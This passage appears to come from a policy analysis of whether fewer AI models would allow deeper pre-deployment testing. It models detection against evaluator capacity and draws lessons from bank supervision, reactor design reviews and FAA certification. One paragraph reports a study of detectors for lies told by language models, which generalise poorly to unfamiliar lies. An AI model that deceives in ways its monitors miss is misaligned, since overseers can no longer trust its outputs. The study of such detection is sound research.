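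The teams could keep up by cutting the time per model to 2.5 team-weeks. They would have to cut a little more, because releases come in clusters and teams with no spare time can't catch up after a busy month. Testing less as the queue grows can be the right decision. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, modelled someone who runs imperfect tests one after another while customers wait. They found that, under certain conditions, the tester should accept less certainty as the queue gets longer, and should sometimes give a verdict that goes against the test results.

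That model trades off accuracy against delay. When review is voluntary, developers don't have to wait for it, so an AI model in the backlog may already be on sale. The harm from delay is then that people use untested models.

### Counting the faults that tests miss

To compare many models with few, we need to know how the chance of finding a fault depends on effort. The simplest assumption is that each team-week has the same chance of revealing a fault that earlier weeks missed. The chance of finding the fault within *d* team-weeks is then 1 − exp(−*kd*), where *k* measures how quickly tests find faults. With *k* = 0.1, one team has just under a 10% chance of finding the fault in the first week, a 50% chance by the end of week seven and an 86% chance by the end of week twenty.

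This formula comes from search theory, which US Navy researchers developed during the Second World War to find submarines. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) lists it among the most frequently used. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, proves that if a target is equally likely to be in any of several places, and all are equally easy to search, the best plan splits the effort equally. By the same reasoning, evaluators with *C* team-weeks and *N* equally risky models should spend *C*/*N* on each. If each model has a serious fault with probability *q*, then:

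expected number of undetected faulty models = *N* × *q* × exp(−*kC*/*N*)

The table uses *C* = 100, *k* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.2. The last column gives the share of total use that involves a model with an undetected fault, if people use all the models equally.

| Models | Team-weeks each | Chance of detecting a fault | Undetected faulty models | Share of use exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 86% | 0.14 | 2.7% |
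| 10 | 10 | 63% | 0.74 | 7.4% |
| 20 | 5 | 39% | 2.43 | 12.1% |
| 40 | 2.5 | 22% | 6.23 | 15.6% |

The bottom row shows the queue example after the teams cut their testing time. If they had kept to three team-weeks and left seven models untested, they would have missed nearly the same number of faulty models, about 6.3 instead of 6.2.

With twenty models, the expected number of undetected faulty models is 18 times as high as with five, because there are four times as many faulty models and each is about 4.5 times as likely to escape the shallower testing. If people would use AI just as much either way, each of the twenty models has a quarter as many users as each of the five, which cancels the factor of four. The expected share of use that falls on undetected faulty models is then 2.7% with five models and 12.1% with twenty, and the difference is due only to the depth of testing.

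The number of models still matters if the danger comes from attackers, who can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. If faults occur independently, the chance that at least one model has an undetected fault is 13% with five models and 92% with twenty.

More evaluators could make up for the difference in depth. Giving each of twenty models 20 team-weeks would take 400 team-weeks, four times the original effort. That means eight teams instead of two, or 40 people instead of 10 at five per team. The exposed share of use would fall to 2.7%, the same as with five models. An attacker would still have a 42% chance of finding at least one faulty model, because there would be four times as many models to try.

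The chosen values also happen to be close to the best case for having fewer models. The effect of depth depends on *k* × *C*, which is 10 here, and the percentage-point difference between five and twenty models is largest when *k* × *C* is about 9. If tests were ten times worse at finding faults, the exposed share would be 16.4% with five models and 19.0% with twenty. If they were ten times better, it would be almost zero with five models and 0.1% with twenty. Having fewer models helps most when the tests are good but evaluators don't have enough time to use them properly.

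### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the share of use exposed to an undetected fault.

| Assumption | Five models | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 2.7% | 12.1% |
| Tests can find at most 60% of faults | 9.6% | 15.3% |
| The same limit, but tests work ten times as fast | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Each doubling of effort adds about five percentage points to detection | 10.0% | 12.1% |
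| The twenty models form five families, and half the work on each model carries over to its relatives | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| The same families, but all the work carries over | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Each of the five models takes 2.3 times as much work to test | 8.4% | 12.1% |
| Each of the five models takes four times as much work to test | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Risk is unequal, and the five riskiest models remain | 8.1% | 7.0% |

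Even if there is a limit to what tests can find, the case for fewer models holds as long as evaluators are still well below it. The case fails if they reach the limit within a few weeks, because testing each model in more depth is then worth almost nothing.

Some tests seem to have such a limit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. They scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With the most data and full access to the models' internal workings, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. More training examples usually made them slightly worse at detecting the unfamiliar lies. Extra weeks are therefore more useful if evaluators spend them on new kinds of test.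 *DepthBenchCAD* (2026), a study of auditing computer-aided design programs, also found that when the budget was fixed, checking each program more thoroughly could make the overall evaluation less reliable, because it left less money for other tasks and repeated runs.

In other tests, extra effort keeps finding more, but with diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised models' success rate by about the same number of percentage points. It gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. If fault detection improved at that rate, going from five to twenty team-weeks would raise it only from 39% to 50%. Having fewer models would still help, but the benefit would be small.

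How fast returns diminish also depends on the model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that models solved most of the cyber tasks they could solve with less than 2.5 million tokens, and that raising the limit to 5 million added almost nothing. According to AISI, many models used to level off quickly like this, but frontier models since November 2025 have benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Deeper testing is probably worth more for the newest models than for their predecessors, at least in cybersecurity.

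Suppose the twenty models form five families of four, such as different sizes of one release. If half of what evaluators learn about each model also applies to its three relatives, each model gets the equivalent of 12.5 team-weeks of testing instead of five. This removes about two-thirds of the advantage of having only five models. If everything evaluators learn applies across the family, the advantage disappears.

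Carry-over is less reliable between developers. When Goyal and colleagues gave their detectors only the text of the replies, scores ranged from 0.78 for a Mistral model to 0.91 for a Gemma model. Access to the model's internal workings improved detection much more for Mistral than for Gemma. An evaluator who concluded from Gemma that the text was enough would have missed many of Mistral's lies.

If developers made fewer models, each would probably be larger, with more features and more kinds of users, and so would take longer to test. The five models get four times as many team-weeks each, so their advantage disappears if each also needs four times as much work.

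Bank supervision gives a more favourable estimate. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) modelled how supervisors divide a fixed number of hours among banks to reduce the risk of distress, and fitted the model to records of the hours Federal Reserve staff worked. They estimated that a bank 10% larger takes only about 6% more hours to supervise equally well. At that rate, a bank four times as large needs about 2.3 times the hours. If AI models were like banks in this respect, the case for fewer would hold, although five models would still expose 8.4% of use.

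But a bank's size is the value of its assets, and AI models have no obvious equivalent. One possible measure is the length of the tasks a model can do. AISI found that the number of tokens needed for cyber and software tasks grows as the time a skilled person would take to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1. If a model could do tasks four times as long, testing it at the limit of its ability would then take 2.6 to 4 times as many tokens. That is worse than the estimate for banks, and at the upper end it would cancel the benefit of having fewer models. The comparison is imperfect because tokens cost far less than expert time. AISI's average run with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10.

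**Unequal risk.** Now suppose that five of the twenty models each have a 60% chance of a serious fault and the other fifteen each have about a 7% chance, which keeps the average at 20%. Evaluators who know this shouldn't divide their time equally. Hong explains that when searching two places, the best plan is to start with the likelier one and switch once further searching there is worth no more than starting on the other. Here, evaluators should spend about 22 team-weeks on each risky model before starting on the safer ones. They have only enough time to spend 20 on each risky model, so they should spend all of it on those five.

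That reduces the exposed share of use from 12.1% to 7.0% without removing any models. Whether removing fifteen would help further depends on which ones go. If the remaining five are a typical mix, exposure falls below 3%. If they are the five risky ones, everybody has to use a risky model, and exposure rises to 8.1%. The case for fewer models therefore fails if a reduction removes mainly safe models, which could easily happen because the smaller and weaker models that a company might drop first are often less dangerous.

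Unequal use has a similar effect. If all models are equally risky but five of them account for 80% of use, testing only those five reduces exposure to 6.2%.

Targeting requires evaluators to know where the risk is. Hong shows that the best plan given the searcher's beliefs can actually do worse than another plan. If evaluators spent all their time on five models that were no riskier than the rest, 15.7% of use would be exposed, more than if they had tested all twenty equally. Fewer models would give them less opportunity to make this mistake.

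**Faults that reach more users.** With five models, a missed fault affects 20% of use, compared with 5% when there are twenty. The exposed shares already allow for this, so on average five models are still safer. But averages hide the worst cases:

| Share of use exposed | Chance with five models | Chance with twenty models |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 13% | 92% |
| 20% or more | 13% | 22% |
| 40% or more | 0.7% | 0.15% |

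A failure that affects at least 40% of use is unlikely in both cases, but it is more than four times as likely with five models as with twenty. Someone mainly worried about a very large failure could therefore prefer twenty models, even though average exposure is higher with twenty. If the harm from a fault grows in proportion to its users, five models are clearly better. They stop being better if harm grows slightly faster than the square of the number of users, so that doubling the users more than quadruples the harm.

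The calculation also leaves out that different models could check one another. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) compares several different versions of a program working together with a single version that has had all the testing. It reports that experiments found the combined system more reliable on average. This would matter for an organisation that compares answers from several models, but it wouldn't help someone who uses a single chatbot.

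### Published models of overloaded regulators

Patent examiners also have limited time to search earlier inventions before deciding whether an application is new. Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* followed individual American examiners through promotions that reduced their time for each application. After promotion, they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. This supports the assumption that less time means more missed faults, but it doesn't favour the exponential formula over any other.

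*Patent Office in Innovation Policy* (Caillaud and Duchêne, 2009) adds an effect that the calculation above leaves out. In its model, examiners make more mistakes as applications increase, and companies know it. Suppose a patent is worth $100,000 and an application costs $20,000. A company with an unoriginal invention will apply once the chance of a mistaken grant exceeds 20%. These extra applications overload the examiners further, which encourages still more bad applications. The same rules can therefore lead either to companies doing a lot of research and applying only for good inventions, or to companies doing little research and the office granting many bad patents.

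If developers behaved like this, the fault probability *q* would rise with the number of models, because a developer who expects shallow testing has less reason to find and fix faults first. If *q* rose from 20% to 30% with twenty models, the exposed share would rise from 12.1% to 18.2%, which would strengthen the case for fewer models. But Caillaud and Duchêne also find that a penalty for rejected applications helps, because it especially discourages weak ones. A limit on the total number could keep out good ones too. The comparison is limited because a patent applicant needs the office's approval, while a developer under voluntary review can release a model that did badly.

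A study of American food inspections suggests that oversight may deteriorate more suddenly than the formula implies. Tchuente (2026), in *Scale and Capacity Limits in Decentralized FDA Food-Safety Enforcement*, analysed inspections by county from 2009 to 2019. In counties with more than about 71 food businesses, inspections per business levelled off or fell as the number of businesses grew, while a rising share of inspections found serious violations. Tchuente doesn't claim that crossing this threshold caused the change, and the data include only the violations inspectors found, not those they missed. Still, we would expect this pattern if inspectors in the largest counties had too much to do.

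Central monitoring may be an alternative to having fewer businesses. An earlier paper, *Too Big to Monitor?* (Tchuente, 2025), models the choice between cheap local monitoring and more expensive central monitoring when problems at one site affect others. Above a certain number of connected sites, central monitoring is better despite its cost, because it takes those effects into account. Data on American nursing homes partly fit this result. Severe failures become more common in counties with more than about seven homes and in chains with more than about 34. Applied to AI, this reasoning would support having one body oversee all the models that share a base model or a developer, so that a fault in one prompts a check of the others.

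## Evidence from banks: whether the largest firms get better supervision

The US Federal Reserve records how many hours its supervisors spend on individual banks. Economists have used these records to study whether more supervision makes a bank safer, and whether one large bank takes less work to supervise than several small ones. Nobody has published comparable records for AI evaluation.

Besides checking that banks follow written rules, supervisors meet managers, read internal reports, judge how well a bank controls its risks, and rate it from 1 (least worrying) to 5. Twelve regional Reserve Banks do most of this work. Each has its own staff and oversees the bank holding companies (companies that own banks) in its district.

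### Similar banks with different ranks

Supervisors spend more time on banks already in trouble, so comparing closely supervised banks with the rest would be misleading. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using the Federal Reserve district boundaries, which date from 1913 and no longer match where the big banks are. In 2014, the second-largest bank in the St Louis district had $24 billion in assets, while the fifth largest in the New York district had $516 billion.

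The researchers expected each Reserve Bank to concentrate on its own largest banks, either because senior managers can follow only a few closely or because a large failure would hurt the regional economy. Records from 2006 to 2014 support this. The top-ranked banks, roughly the five largest in each district, received two to three times as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity, performance and rating would predict.

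Hirtle and colleagues then matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, and compared their results from 1991 to 2014. Where they had records of supervisors' hours, the top-ranked banks received about twice as many as their matches.

| Average | Top-ranked banks | Similar banks ranked lower elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in district | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| Loans in default or seriously overdue | 1.43% | 1.90% |
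| Volatility of return on assets (percentage points) | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Return on assets | 1.02% | 0.97% |
| Annual growth in assets | 11.0% | 10.7% |

The top-ranked banks were less risky than the banks they were compared with, but about as profitable, and they grew about as fast. The clearest difference was in earnings volatility, which was still about 30% lower after the researchers adjusted for differences between districts. The difference in bad loans is less certain. It was small in normal times but much larger, about 0.8 percentage points, in downturns. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours reduce earnings volatility by 9 to 10%. This improves a bank's safety as much as adding capital equal to 1.5 to 2% of its assets.

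This safety may have drawbacks. After the adjustment for districts, top-ranked banks grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a slowdown of two points. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used differences in how strict supervisors were during the financial crisis of 2007–09, and found that stricter supervision made troubled banks admit losses and close sooner. This saved money for the government's deposit insurer but reduced lending.

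The study also doesn't show what supervisors did with the extra hours. Top-ranked banks didn't receive significantly more enforcement actions, and they were no more likely to have a risk committee. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that frequent contact with supervisors may give a bank's own risk managers more influence, but they couldn't test this. They also couldn't fully rule out some other advantage of being a big bank in a small district.

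The comparison leaves out the very largest American banks because there are no comparable lower-ranked banks. The largest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets. The results therefore come mostly from medium-sized banks that were prominent locally.

### How hours grow with size

Eisenbach and colleagues, whose model supplied a figure for the calculation above, studied about 770 bank holding companies from 1998 to 2014. Those with less than $10 billion in assets got an average of about 310 hours of supervision a year, or roughly two months of one person's time. Larger ones got about 6,900 hours, the work of three or four full-time supervisors.

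Supervisory hours rise almost in proportion to a bank's assets. A bank four times as large gets about 3.8 times the hours, but by the estimate used earlier it needs only about 2.3 times as many for the same level of safety. It therefore gets about 1.6 times the hours that equal treatment would require. Eisenbach and colleagues infer that supervisors care disproportionately about failures at large banks, which could spread to the rest of the economy.

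The estimated economies of scale depend on what kind of trouble supervisors are trying to prevent. "Severe stress" here means that a bank fails or gets one of the two worst ratings.

| Trouble to prevent | Extra hours needed for a bank twice as large | Hours saved if twenty equal banks became five |
|---|---|---|
| Severe stress | 43% | 49% |
| Failure | 52% | 43% |
| Very low profits | 69% | 28% |

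The last column extends their estimates to a merger of every four banks into one. This is an extrapolation, because they compared banks of different sizes rather than following banks through mergers. Even so, it is the best evidence from banking that concentration could save oversight effort. Eisenbach and colleagues also infer that breaking up large banks would significantly increase risk unless supervisors got many more staff.

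### What the other banks lost

Some of the time supervisors spend on one bank is taken from other banks in its district. Eisenbach and colleagues found that a bank got fewer supervisory hours when the others in its district needed more, even if its own size and rating were the same. The needs of banks in other districts made little difference, as expected, since each Reserve Bank has its own staff.

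The same thing happened on a larger scale after the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about 50%, but it also began supervising new institutions, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and shifted its attention towards large banks. Supervisory hours at a small bank of a given size and rating fell by more than 20%.

Eisenbach and colleagues used their model to estimate how the yearly probability of severe stress, which averaged 5.3%, would have changed under different policies. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The first and third rows cover only the years that the policy would have affected.

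| Policy | Banks under $10 billion | Larger banks | All banks equally | All banks, weighted by assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift towards large banks after 2008 | −1.10 | +0.12 | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| No extra hours for top-ranked banks | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.57 | +0.01 |
| 2014 staffing levels from 2007 onwards | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.78 | −0.49 |

The shift after 2008 made large banks slightly safer and small banks considerably riskier. It did net harm if every bank counts equally, but the gains and losses almost cancel if banks are weighted by assets. Someone who thinks large failures do disproportionate damage could reasonably approve of the shift. The extra hours for top-ranked banks also left other banks worse off, so the benefits Hirtle and colleagues measured at the top-ranked banks overstate the benefit to the banking system.

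Earlier hiring is the only policy in the table that would have helped substantially under every way of counting the banks. Supervisors already spend more than three times as many hours on a bank with one of the two worst ratings as on one with the best, but according to the model, they would have to shift still more hours from safe banks to risky ones to prevent as many failures as possible. Doing so would also have cut the yearly probability of failure by about 0.2 percentage points, from 0.5%, with the same staff and the same number of banks.

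### The value of more hours

Doubling supervisory hours at a bank reduces its probability of severe stress the next year by about 2.3 percentage points on average, and by about 8 points at the riskiest banks. Eisenbach and colleagues got this estimate by using differences in hours unrelated to the bank's condition, such as those caused by the workload elsewhere in its district. Without that step, extra hours appear to have no effect, because troubled banks get the most hours. The same problem would arise with AI evaluation. If evaluators spend the most time on the most dangerous models, thoroughly tested models could have more incidents than lightly tested ones even if the testing works well.

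Eisenbach and colleagues also roughly estimate the value of more supervision. Raising the Federal Reserve's supervisory budget by 1% would have cost $16 million in 2017 and reduced the average probability of bank failure by 0.012 percentage points. With $19 trillion of bank assets and bankruptcy costs of about 12% of assets, that reduction would save about $270 million a year. Matching increases at the two other federal bank supervisors would bring the total cost to $47 million.

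The estimated benefit is probably too high, because the calculation applies the average reduction in failures to all bank assets, and most of the banks that failed were small. The yearly probability of failure was 0.08% when weighted by assets, compared with 0.53% when every bank counts equally. If extra hours reduced both probabilities by the same proportion, the saving would be about $41 million, slightly less than the cost for all three agencies. But the calculation leaves out the damage bank failures do to the wider economy, which could easily be larger than the bankruptcy costs.

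Governments don't always hire more supervisors, even when the case for it looks good. PYMNTS's *Bank Examiner Shortage Looms Amid Changing Risk Landscape* reports that members of Congress complained about staffing at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the other two supervisors. They said it had withdrawn more than 200 job offers to examiners and then cut its workforce by 20% in 2025, or about 1,250 positions.

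Hours are also an imperfect measure of supervision quality. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) found in *Noisy Experts?* that examiners' personal judgement adds noise to bank ratings. Replacing that judgement with a simple algorithm worsened predictions of a bank's health, but moderate limits on examiners' discretion could improve them. An agency might therefore get better results from the same number of hours.

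### Whether the findings carry over to AI

Hirtle and colleagues show that supervisors' attention works on the banks that receive it. They don't show that having fewer banks makes supervision less work, because they compared banks that got more or less attention rather than districts with many or few banks. A bank's rank is also relative to the others in its district, so every district has five largest banks, however many others there are.

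The economies of scale that Eisenbach and colleagues found only moderately support the argument for fewer models. If they applied to AI, five larger models in the earlier calculation would leave 7.6% to 10.0% of use exposed, depending on the kind of trouble, compared with 12.1% for twenty models.

The savings from supervising larger banks may not carry over to AI models. A large bank may be easier to keep safe partly because its loans are spread over more borrowers and regions, so one bad market is less likely to make it fail. Eisenbach and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the savings. A larger AI model doesn't become safer in this way, and a single jailbreak may unlock several of its dangerous abilities.

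The bank studies are also about companies, so they are more comparable to auditing AI developers than to testing their models. Even for audits, a merger may not free any staff. Hirtle and colleagues found that supervisors spend more time on banks with more subsidiaries, even when total assets are the same. By their estimates, a bank with twice the assets and twice the subsidiaries gets about 2.5 times the hours. If two identical banks merged and kept all their subsidiaries, supervisors would spend about 25% more time on the combined bank than on the two separately. Supervisors might not need the extra time, but this is how they have divided their hours in practice. Two AI developers that merged and kept all their models could likewise take up more of auditors' time than they did separately.

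Bank supervisors also have powers that most AI evaluators lack. They see confidential records and return to the same bank year after year. They can set deadlines for fixing weaknesses, and a bank that misses a deadline may face fines or limits on its growth and dividends. The measured benefit of an extra hour of supervision includes the effect of these powers. An extra hour of voluntary testing before a release would probably achieve less, because the developer can ignore the result.

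Beyhagdi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied confidential ratings of 2,593 American bank holding companies and found that supervisors produce useful information that isn't in public disclosures. How much they produce depends on their access to information that is hard to quantify, such as impressions of a bank's management. According to Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a summary of recent research, examinations are more informative when supervisors work near the bank and examine it on site. An AI evaluator who tests a model remotely through a capped connection misses much of this information, even if there are only a few models to evaluate.

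Finally, bank supervisors have had many failures to learn from. Correia and colleagues found that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. But failures were so rare among the banks Hirtle and colleagues matched that the researchers had to use bad loans and volatile earnings as warning signs instead. AI evaluators have neither a long record of failures nor an agreed set of warning signs, so they can't yet estimate how much an extra week of testing reduces the risk of a serious incident.

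## How review capacity has limited new reactors, aircraft and medicines

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and medicines examine a new product or operator before it can start. Their work is closer to pre-deployment evaluation than that of bank supervisors, who watch companies already in business. All of these regulators have at some time had more applications than they could handle. Some made applicants wait, some tried to limit how many could enter, and others delegated work to the companies or hired more reviewers.

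These reviews are compulsory, unlike the American review of AI models. A drug company can't sell a new drug while its application is in the queue, so delay costs it money and it complains. This makes a shortage of reviewers much easier to see than it is in AI.

### Limiting the number of designs: British reactors

In August 2007 the UK's nuclear regulators began generic design assessment, in which they check a reactor's design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. Four vendors entered: AECL of Canada, Areva of France, GE-Hitachi and Toshiba-Westinghouse. In the first step, the regulators found no reason to rule out any of the designs.

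The later steps would take inspectors much longer. The government doubted that inspectors could assess more than three designs at once within the planned three to three and a half years, so it prepared to drop one. The Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform's *Prioritisation process announced for Generic Design Assessment* (2008) describes how companies that might run the reactors could nominate and rank up to three designs, after which ministers would recommend three to the regulators.

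The plan to limit the number of reactor designs is a close precedent for the argument about AI models, because officials explicitly intended it to save reviewers' time. But the ranking depended heavily on commercial prospects, because officials wanted the designs most likely to be licensed and running between 2016 and 2022. A very safe design could have lost its place because nobody planned to buy it.

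Ministers didn't have to exclude any designs. AECL deferred its design in April 2008 and GE-Hitachi suspended its own, which left two designs, as World Nuclear News' *UK reactor design assessment on schedule* (2009) reported.

Even with only two designs, the work took longer than planned. Regulators had expected to finish in 2011, but the Fukushima accident that March gave them new questions to answer. In December they gave Areva's design, the EPR, only an interim acceptance, with some issues still open. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (2012) published its closing report a year later, more than five years after the process began. Westinghouse paused work on its AP1000 design at the interim stage because it had no British customer, and didn't get final acceptance until 2017. Three or four designs might have taken longer still, but we can't tell from this case whether reviewing fewer designs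 made the reviews any deeper.

### What one thorough review costs: NuScale's reactor

At the end of 2016, after eight years of preliminary discussions, the American company NuScale asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify a small reactor design. Certification would let power companies use the design without the NRC reviewing it from scratch each time. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its safety evaluation in August 2020, just within its 42-month schedule. Reviews of earlier designs had typically taken seven to ten years from application to certification, though that includes a final rulemaking stage.

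NuScale's application ran to 12,000 pages, and the company made another 2 million pages available for checking, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*. Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts* reports that the NRC spent more than 250,000 staff hours on the application and charged about $70 million in fees. Those hours equal the work of roughly 40 people working full time for three and a half years. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) doesn't name NuScale, but its figures are consistent with that total. Six design certifications took between 108,000 and 257,104 hours each, averaging 179,395.

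Under the earlier assumptions, a full AISI evaluation of one AI model takes 28 team-weeks, or about 5,600 person-hours for a team of five. The NRC therefore spent as much time on one reactor design as AISI would need to fully evaluate about 45 models.

The fees were still a small part of NuScale's costs. The company said it had spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of staff time preparing the application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. Taxpayers covered some of this, since the Department of Energy had put more than $400 million into the design since 2014.

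A simpler reactor was not cheaper to review. NuScale's design had about one-third as many safety systems as a large conventional reactor, and the NRC originally forecast that the review would cost $40 million. The Nuclear Energy Institute complained in *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) that the cost of reviewing a design had more than quadrupled since the late 1990s, after inflation, even though newer designs were safer. The institute represents the industry and wanted lower fees, but its figures for earlier reviews came from the NRC.

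NuScale caused some of the extra work by applying before it had finished the design. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes 29 especially difficult issues. Tests of a new emergency cooling valve led to many design changes during the review, which the staff then had to check. NuScale also made changes because the nuclear reaction might restart after the emergency cooling system came on. A shallower review might have missed faults like these.

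The NRC also wasted some effort. It divided the review among many branches, and reviewers didn't always know how much their part mattered to the overall risk, so some spent too long on minor issues. Managers had no good way to compare hours with progress, and the staff exceeded its internal estimates before anyone dealt with the problem.

### Faster reactor reviews since 2024

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act partly to make reactor reviews quicker and cheaper. The act, which became law in July 2024, lowered the hourly rate that applicants pay for reviews of advanced reactors. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to set an 18-month limit for a final decision on building and operating a new reactor.

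The NRC immediately changed its target for new reactors to 18 months, but the target is less strict than the order. It covers the time from the NRC's acceptance of an application to the final safety evaluation, while the order covers the time from the first required step to the final decision. The NRC has left the binding deadlines to a future rule.

It has met the target for construction permits so far:

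| Project | Decision | Length of review |
|---|---|---|
| TerraPower, Wyoming | Construction permit | 18 months |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | Construction permit | 14 months |
| Long Mott, Texas | Construction permit | 18 months |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | Construction permit for a test reactor | 10 months |
| NuScale US460 | Design approval | 22 months |

The figures for TerraPower, Kairos and NuScale come from the NRC (2025), and the figure for Clinch River comes from a later NRC announcement (2026). The Long Mott permit came in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026).

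Comparing these times with NuScale's first review overstates the improvement, because the NRC still has much of its work to do after it issues a construction permit. The company can build the reactor, but needs a separate operating licence before loading fuel. The fairest comparison is between the reviews of NuScale's two designs, which took 42 and 22 months, though by the second review the staff already knew the company and its basic technology. Familiarity helped even more with Hermes 2, which is very similar to Hermes 1 and took 60% fewer resources to review.

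Some of the time saved came from doing less review work. The NRC says it finished TerraPower's review nine months early partly by streamlining the work of its outside advisory committee and the environmental review. This may have cut only unnecessary work, as the industry had long wanted. But none of the reactors in the table is running yet, so there are no safety records to show whether the shorter reviews missed anything.

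The NRC has also not yet had to keep up this pace with many more applications. At the end of 2025 it was preparing for ten new ones. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called on the NRC to improve how it assesses its staffing needs before applications increase sharply.

Meanwhile, NRC staff are rewriting most of the agency's rules. An official quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) said 33 rule changes were in progress, compared with the usual three to six a year. In a letter that September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of its changes on safety. It also asked how many staff hours the rewriting had taken and how much of its cost the NRC was passing on to other licence holders, including medical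 ones.

### Making applicants wait: the FAA's backlog

The Federal Aviation Administration must certify charter airlines, flying schools, repair stations and other aviation businesses before they can operate. In October 2013 it had 1,029 applicants waiting, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weak Processes Have Led to a Backlog of Flight Standards Certification Applications* (2014). Of these, 138 had been waiting for more than three years, and one since August 2006.

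The applicants were businesses, so this backlog is weak evidence of how the FAA reviews new aircraft designs. But it does show that new applications can be delayed when the same staff also handle existing operators, whose safety FAA inspectors put first. The agency halted most new certifications in March 2011 because of uncertainty about its budget, and its north-western region twice stopped taking on new ones between July 2012 and May 2013.

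The inspector general, who audits the Transportation Department, blamed the backlog largely on bad management. Three offices of roughly similar size in the north-western region had very different results:

| Office | Inspectors | Certifications completed in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Portland | 19 | 28 |
| Seattle | 26 | 14 |
| Denver | 15 | 6 |

Portland completed almost four times as many certifications per inspector as Denver. Denver's managers said they had more unplanned work than other offices and were short of staff. But the office's three vacancies dated from 2012, almost two years after it last certified a new air operator.

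The FAA also took applications in the order they arrived, so one complicated airline could hold up a dozen simple businesses. Offices could skip a difficult application when they lacked the staff for it, but seldom did. Regional managers could send applications to less busy offices, and 25 offices had no waiting list. The north-western region didn't use this option, partly because its managers didn't know which offices had inspectors to spare.

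The delays mainly hurt the applicants. One agricultural aviation company in Colorado applied in April 2011 and was still 30th of 42 in Denver's queue when the auditors checked. The delays also protected established operators from competition. But they didn't require inspectors to examine anyone less carefully, and the public wasn't flying with uncertified operators in the meantime.

### Delegating the work: the 737 MAX

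The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises private individuals and companies to do much of the checking. At a large manufacturer such as Boeing, a special unit of the company's own employees examines drawings and test results and decides whether a part meets the FAA's rules. The FAA supervises the unit and can keep any decision for itself. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004) found that people outside the agency did more than 90% of its certification work.

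Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to end this arrangement and do all the work itself.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like older 737s. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far the software could move the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose.

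The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the process let them misunderstand MCAS. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that FAA guidance didn't properly cover adding new technology to an existing type of aircraft. FAA engineers also lacked knowledge they needed to make informed safety decisions, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The FAA conceded that poor communication with Boeing and among its own staff had left it with an incomplete understanding of the flight control changes.

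A second concern was independence. The House transportation committee's September 2020 report cited a Boeing survey of employees who did work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of those who replied had perceived potential undue pressure. Reviewers whose salary and promotion depend on the manufacturer may find it hard to delay an important aircraft, even if no one tells them to approve it.

The inquiries show that delegated work still takes supervisors' time. An FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did work for the agency, and the overseers needed enough expertise to recognise which decisions were too important to delegate. A fully staffed FAA might still have missed the fault, because some of the failures were in what Boeing told the agency and how FAA staff shared that information.

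In December 2020 Congress tightened FAA control over these units, including who could work in them. In 2019 the FAA took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for each new 787. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do these inspections again in alternate weeks. The agency said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production, so even after the crashes it continued to use delegation to get more oversight from the same staff.

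### Paying for more drug reviewers

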